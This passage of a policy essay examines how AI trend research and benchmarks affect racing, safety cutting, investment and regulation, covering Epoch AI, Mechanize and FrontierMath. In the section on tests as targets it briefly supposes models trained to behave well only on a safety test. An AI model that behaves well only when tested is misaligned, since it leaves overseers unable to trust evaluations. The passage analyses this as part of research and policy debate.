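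In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with this probability:

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

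Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in decisive races. In these races, small leads matter a lot, so rivals who discover that they are close will cut safety sharply. If luck matters more, cutting safety gains them little, and secrecy is the greater danger. A weak state that can't see how far behind it is may take risks in the hope of winning, and sometimes wins by luck. In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch happens when m is about 6.

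Publicity may do little harm even in a very decisive race. With the same μ and enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own because it thought it was far behind. By 1961, the Americans had learned that they were ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. But they had more than 1,000 by 1965, so they built most of them after learning this. The example shows that false beliefs can start a race, but it is poor evidence that accurate information would have stopped this one.

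The race models above concern information about how capable rivals are, but information about whether rivals have stopped can have a different effect. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in roughly that position. Each keeps improving its technology until it stops for good, and every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

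If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they will race no further than the point where each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, each may wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting more attractive, but very fast detection makes stopping safe again.

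Public data on chips and training runs could help companies slow down together if it quickly showed that a rival had paused. A database that takes six months to record a training run wouldn't help much.

AI companies probably learn little about their rivals from published test scores, since they can test one another's released models themselves. They know much less about models that a rival uses only internally. METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is therefore closer to the kind of information that does harm in the race models. The special access that made the finding valuable to funders also made competitors more likely to learn something new from it.

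### Whether trend data speeds AI up

In the 2024 interview, Filan asked Sevilla whether Epoch's research might speed up AI progress. Sevilla said that to some extent it would, because people who understand AI better can build better AI. But he thought companies already knew much of what Epoch published, and he doubted that the work was critical to them.

Filan then mentioned research suggesting that outsiders who try hard to forecast world events can do about as well as intelligence analysts with secret information, and he raised the possibility that Epoch might likewise understand AI trends better than the companies did. Sevilla partly agreed, because companies concentrate on details while Epoch looks at the whole field. But this weakens his earlier defence, since anything Epoch sees that the companies have missed could help those companies.

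Epoch's data is more likely to influence outsiders such as investors. A chart of steady growth could persuade them to pay for a data centre. When Epoch announced its founding in 2022, one commenter worried that its work might get people excited about building larger models, and pointed out that The Economist had presented that work under the title "The blessings of scale".

Epoch staff discussed such risks before publishing. One of them recalled three long discussions about particular pieces of work, none of which changed the content much, and at least three other occasions when such concerns affected a decision.

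Nobody seems to have measured how much trend data speeds up AI progress. If it made the whole field 0.1% faster for ten years, a capability otherwise due at the end of that period would arrive about four days earlier, compared with about six months earlier if the field were 5% faster. A 5% speedup seems far too high for charts of past growth, but a popular test that changed what companies work on could have a larger effect than those charts.

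### Epoch's neutrality and Mechanize

In its 2025 statement, Epoch AI acknowledges that its work on tests, scaling and the obstacles to larger models may help developers, but says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society. The organisation says it is neutral and will do projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided that their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Sevilla told Filan that he changed his mind from day to day about whether society would benefit from more time.

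The issue became much more heated in 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, and three other employees left to start Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, and aims to automate all work. Fortune reports that Besiroglu expected wages to rise for work that AI couldn't do. The Arab Times quotes Anthony Aguirre, who thought automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans".

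Some critics on online forums felt betrayed. One argued that Mechanize's founders had accepted money from people who wanted to make AI safer and used it to study trends in capabilities, and that they were now allegedly using the results to speed AI up. The critic admitted not knowing which results they were using.

An Epoch employee answered that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that the AI safety community would live in a bubble if it relied only on committed advocates for its forecasts. Another commenter thought donors had misunderstood Epoch's values and shouldn't assume that a group cares about AI safety just because it works on related subjects.

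A third commenter questioned Sevilla's claim that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. Epoch's staff knew far more about AI than most readers, yet several had just made what the commenter considered a terrible decision. One case doesn't refute a claim about averages, and the founders would dispute that the decision was bad. But the case shows that well-informed people can want very different things. Another Epoch co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

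Keeping Epoch AI's results secret wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, because the founders would still have had their skills and contacts. Donors could use grant conditions to restrict what staff do with a funded project, but staff would still know what they had learned. Epoch says it may negotiate a fair price when former staff want to make money from work they did there. This might compensate Epoch, but it wouldn't satisfy a donor who objects to the new use.

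### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch's relationship with OpenAI caused another loss of trust. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and used it to launch its model o3. Until Epoch disclosed this support in December 2024, it had told only those contributors who asked that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch calls this a mistake in its 2025 statement.

OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. Readers can't tell from a high score whether OpenAI trained on the problems. This uncertainty also applies to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier.

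One way to investigate would be to compare companies across several tests. If OpenAI's models beat Google's by much more on FrontierMath than on equally hard mathematics that neither company has seen, special access is a possible explanation, though OpenAI's models could also be unusually good at the kind of mathematics in FrontierMath. If the gap is similar, there is less reason for concern.

Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, tell every contributor who the funders are, and name the funders publicly when it releases a test. It also promised fair access, either by publishing the test or by letting any company use it for a fee. These changes address favouritism, but they don't stop developers from training for the test, because any company that has the problems can practise on them.

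### When a test becomes a target

A measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a company could raise its model's score on a mathematics test by ten points either by improving the model's general reasoning, which takes a year, or by training it on similar problems, which takes a month. If customers and investors pay attention to the score, the company will be tempted to train on similar problems. If it does, the published scores will show rapid progress, although the model has improved mainly at one kind of problem.

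Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without seeing the actual questions. They can write problems in the same style for training, or release whichever version of the model happens to score best. Keeping the questions private prevents memorisation but not these methods. It also makes errors harder to find, and FrontierMath turned out to have many.

A test can also change what AI can do. A set of hard tasks with automatic marking is very useful for training, because a developer can have a model try the tasks many times and reward its successes. Mechanize's business depends on this overlap between tests and training material. A detailed test of hacking ability could therefore help somebody train a model to hack better, even if the test's creators only wanted to warn people.

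The same effect can be useful when the target is good. If companies competed for the best score on a test of whether models follow safety rules, some of the effort would probably make models safer. But companies could train models to behave well only on that test, so the testers would need to keep changing the tasks. For dangerous abilities, the best compromise is probably to publish the scores and a general description of the method, and give the full tasks only to people who need to check them.

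### Evidence as a reason to wait

The founders of Mechanize have also argued with their critics about evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. One reader objected that they were insisting on empirical evidence and rejecting other kinds of argument.

Governments face a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". If officials act before they have good evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait, a serious risk may arrive before they are ready. Descriptive research can make the choice easier, but it can also give officials an excuse to wait for the next report.

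Waiting for a study can be a mistake for the regulator who thinks there is a 30% chance of fast AI progress. If her losses are spread evenly over ten years and the light rule applies until she decides otherwise, each year of waiting adds 1 to her losses compared with the strict rule. A study that is right 80% of the time would reduce her losses by 0.64 for each year left after it finishes. Waiting is therefore better than adopting the strict rule permanently only if the study takes less than about four years.

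But she can do better than either by adopting the strict rule now and relaxing it if the study finds that progress is slow. She then gets the benefit of the study without delaying the rule. This works only if she can easily reverse the rule. If companies would have to close laboratories they couldn't reopen, waiting would be more attractive.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), warn that a high standard of evidence can postpone regulation indefinitely, as it did for tobacco. AI companies also control much of the information that researchers would need. Casper and his colleagues therefore want early regulation to help produce evidence, for example by making companies document their models and report incidents.

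Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also think governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. But they are much more sceptical of drastic measures against speculative risks, and prefer policies that make society resilient whatever happens. They and Casper's group could both support mandatory incident reports and still disagree about what else to do in the meantime.

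These proposals weaken the excuse for delay because collecting evidence becomes part of the policy. Officials could still ask for more data after every report. A law could limit this by setting a date for the decision and stating what will happen if the evidence is still unclear.

### What secrecy would prevent

Some of these harms come from publishing results, and others would occur even if the researchers kept everything to themselves.

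| Harm | If the results stayed private | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't insure against a loss they now expect | Mostly avoided | Offering insurance before the news comes out |
| Rivals learn that they are close | Reduced, though released models already reveal a lot | Leaving out secrets about particular companies |
| A team learns that it is weak and cuts corners | Unchanged | Safety rules that apply to every team |
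| Investors put more money into AI | Reduced | Reporting obstacles and failures as well as growth |
| Staff use their expertise to speed AI up | Unchanged | Conditions in grants, to a limited extent |
| A funder has special access to a test | Harder to detect | Disclosure and equal access |
| Developers train for a test | Reduced, unless they have the test | Keeping some tasks private and replacing them regularly |
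| Officials wait for more data | Still possible | A deadline for the decision |

A group that withholds its findings from the public may still sell them privately to investors or AI companies. The buyers can then use the findings to speed AI up, while regulators and critics lose the chance to respond. Hirshleifer's example suggests that the buyers may also profit at the expense of people who don't know the findings. For most trend data, publishing is therefore better than selling privately.

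Researchers should consider not building a test at all if its tasks would be more useful for training a dangerous ability than for warning people about it. Selling the test privately wouldn't remove that danger, and even an unpublished copy could leak.
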